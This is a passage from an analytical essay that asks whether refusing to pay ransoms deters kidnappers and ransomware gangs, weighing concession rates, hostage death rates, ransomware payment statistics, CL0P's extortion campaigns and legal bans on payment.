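| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, people who kidnapped Americans won concessions more often than people who kidnapped citizens of the ten supposed payers. After 2001, the two groups' concession rates were 10.7% and 23.8%. By the limit *c*/(*g* + *c*), the lower rate deters kidnappers whose *c* is more than 12% of *g*, while the higher rate deters only those whose *c* is more than 31% of *g*. If kidnappers knew these rates and wanted only concessions, the difference in policy would have affected only those whose *c* was between 12% and 31% of *g*. The study can't show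 what would happen if one country never conceded and another always did.

It still allows a rough estimate of *u*. If concessions raise the number of kidnappings by 87%, then 100 out of every 187 would have happened anyway, which makes *u* about 53%. If they raise it by 26%, *u* is about 79%. With *u* in this range, refusing is better only if a concession is at least half as bad as what happens to a hostage when the government refuses. A government might think so, because ransoms buy weapons and released prisoners may kill again, but a hostage's family probably won't. These estimates of *u* are probably too high for a choice between always conceding and never conceding, because a country that conceded every time might attract many more kidnappers.

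### What happens to the hostages

The evidence that refusal affects hostages after their capture is stronger. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study, which found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages, 32% of their British ones and 12% of those from other Western countries. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* summarises a 2017 study, which found that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States. The study found no evidence that refusing concessions had protected Americans or Britons from being kidnapped.

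Refusal could therefore prevent many kidnappings and still lead to more hostage deaths. At the American death rate, 100 kidnappings lead to 47 deaths. If conceding raised the number of kidnappings to 187 but lowered the death rate to 12%, about 22 hostages would die. This assumes that policy explains the whole difference in death rates, but Jenkins thinks that jihadists' hatred of the United States explains part of it. If hatred explained all of it, conceding would lead to about 88 deaths instead of 47. These estimates don't include people killed with weapons bought with the ransoms.

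More recent figures are inconclusive. In *Rethinking U.S. Hostage Policy in Gaza and Beyond*, Noronha (2024) reports that incidents in which terrorists or hostile governments took Americans hostage had risen by 175% in a decade, and blames American concessions. But Noronha argues for a tougher policy in the brief, and the rise could have many other causes, including worse relations with the governments concerned.

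### Why kidnappers might not respond

A policy can't deter kidnappers who don't believe in it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon. The kidnappers released some hostages but took others, which gave them more to trade. Governments can also get an ally to make the concession. In 1985, hijackers holding Americans in Beirut demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel released 700 after the last hostages were free and denied that the two were connected. According to War on the Rocks, American presidents have long worked with allies in this way while officially ruling out concessions. Some terrorists suspect that governments secretly paid for hostages they claim to have rescued.

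The policy also applies only to the government. American families and companies can pay ransoms, and the government has said it won't prosecute families who do. Unknown people carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and most of them were apparently criminals who wanted cash and didn't care who paid.

Many kidnappers also seize whoever they can find. In some countries, criminal gangs take foreigners without regard to nationality and sell them to terrorist groups. A gang that learns its victim's nationality only afterwards can't respond to one country's policy. If kidnappers choose victims this way, the American policy would have little effect on who is captured but a large effect on who comes home, which is roughly what the West Point and New America studies found. These gangs may still respond to how often foreigners in general are ransomed, so refusal might work if all countries refused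 together.

Other kidnappers want something besides money. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an essay in favour of paying, argues that terrorists usually begin with political demands and ask for money only when those fail. The Islamic State reportedly asked for €100 million for the American journalist James Foley, a sum so large that, according to the essay, the group may not really have wanted a ransom.

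### Ransomware: fewer payments, more attacks

Ransomware should be a better test, because the criminals mostly want money and there are thousands of attacks a year. But even the share of victims who pay is uncertain. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports a steep fall in that share (Computing, *Ransomware payments at record low*). Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, also reports a fall among its own cases (Veeam, *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, 2026). The security firm S-RM, however, found a rise in 2025 (Eastern Eye, *Businesses paying ransom to cyber attackers jump to 24 per cent*).

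| Share of victims who paid | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 78.9% | 72.2% | 63.8% | 28.8% | – |
| Coveware, range of quarterly figures | – | – | 25–36% | 20–27% | 19–23% |
| S-RM | 27.6% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 24.3% | – |

Sophos (2026) surveyed victims whose data had been encrypted and found that 48% had paid, close to the average of the past four years. The four sources count different victims, so their figures aren't comparable. Two show a fall, one shows a recent rise and one shows little change.

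Chainalysis found 50% more claimed attacks in 2025 than in 2024. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks between July and September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. A separate count for the same period, described in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026), also found a record number of victims, although several large organisations had rejected major demands.

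Part of the rise could reflect more refusals rather than more attacks, because gangs usually name victims on public websites to pressure those who haven't paid. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and gangs name every victim who refuses to pay. If the share who pay falls from 50% to 20%, the number of names rises from 500 to 800, a 60% increase with no extra attacks.

The figures also don't show that attackers ignore payment rates. There might have been more attacks if victims had paid more often. Attackers may also have made up for refusals by attacking more people or demanding more from each. Chainalysis had traced $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million, compared with a revised $892 million for 2024, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Total income was therefore roughly flat,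 while income per claimed attack fell by about a third.

Enough victims may still pay to keep ransomware profitable. Even Coveware's record low payment rate of 19% is several times the break-even rate in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*.

The gang CL0P shows how attackers can tolerate a low payment rate. It buys a secret flaw in widely used software, steals data from as many users as it can, and tries to extort each one. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* estimates how many victims paid, and the last column shows the product of its figures.

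| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% | at least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none in Coveware's cases | unknown |

Between CL0P's first and third campaigns, the share of victims who paid fell by nine-tenths, but the number who paid may have doubled. Coveware saw nobody pay in the fourth, yet CL0P ran a fifth in 2025 against users of Oracle software. The fifth campaign also earned little. Coveware expects gangs to return to encrypting data, which puts more pressure on victims, so low payment rates may change the kind of threat before they reduce the number of threats.

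An attacker like CL0P is almost completely unresponsive to any one company's policy on paying, because it steals the data before it considers who will pay. One company's refusal can't prevent that theft and barely changes what the gang earns on average. If victims' refusals deter such gangs at all, they do so collectively, like those of Alice's 10,000 townspeople.

### Refusing because paying doesn't work

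Most companies that refuse to pay probably do so because they would get little for the money, not to deter attackers. Good backups make a decryption key less valuable, and a promise to delete stolen data is hard to trust. When police took down the gang LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 theft from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second gang had samples of it.

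In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when the attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. The median payment across all its cases was $150,000. Suppose a leak would cost a company $1 million, and paying would lower the chance of a leak from 100% to 90%. Paying would reduce the company's expected loss from a leak by $100,000, so a CDT agent would refuse to pay $150,000, even if refusing had no effect on other criminals. Victims with more to gain from paying pay more often. An attack can shut down a manufacturer's factories, and 37% of the industrial and manufacturing companies in S-RM's cases paid.

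Payment figures don't show which victims had a policy of refusing, so it is hard to tell whether refusers keep to their policy. Some victims pay even when they could manage without the decryption key. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports that 30% of victims with fully usable backups paid. Sophos found that 72% of state and local government organisations paid, more than in any other sector, although governments often tell others to refuse. Companies also rarely admit to paying, because they fear that doing so would attract more attacks. If attackers can't find out who pays, a firm policy of refusing gives a company little protection.

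### Banning payment

A legal ban could solve some of these problems, because it is public and covers many targets at once. In July 2025, the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware gangs. Australia instead requires businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours, which should at least improve the data on payments.

Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, but Jenkins says the bans had little apparent effect. He warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground and turn victims' families into criminals. A ban that covers only some targets may also shift threats to the others, as happened when Argentina's guerrillas switched from the government to companies. If ransomware gangs moved from hospitals to private businesses after a ban, this would show that they respond to policy. Hospitals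 would benefit, but the total number of attacks might not fall.

### Threats that nobody made

None of this evidence tests refusal against a threatener like the one in Mechanical Blackmail, who predicts each target's response and doesn't threaten refusers. Databases of kidnappings and cyberattacks include only threats that somebody made, so refusal could deter such threateners every time and the databases would contain no record of it. As in Bob's case, the threats that refusers do receive are weak evidence about *u*.

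Some ransomware gangs study their victims by searching stolen files for the most damaging material, then adjust their threats to fit. But they do this after breaking in, so it helps them decide what to threaten and how much to ask for, rather than whom to attack. To find out whether a reputation for refusing keeps attackers away, researchers would need to know which targets the attackers considered and rejected, and why.
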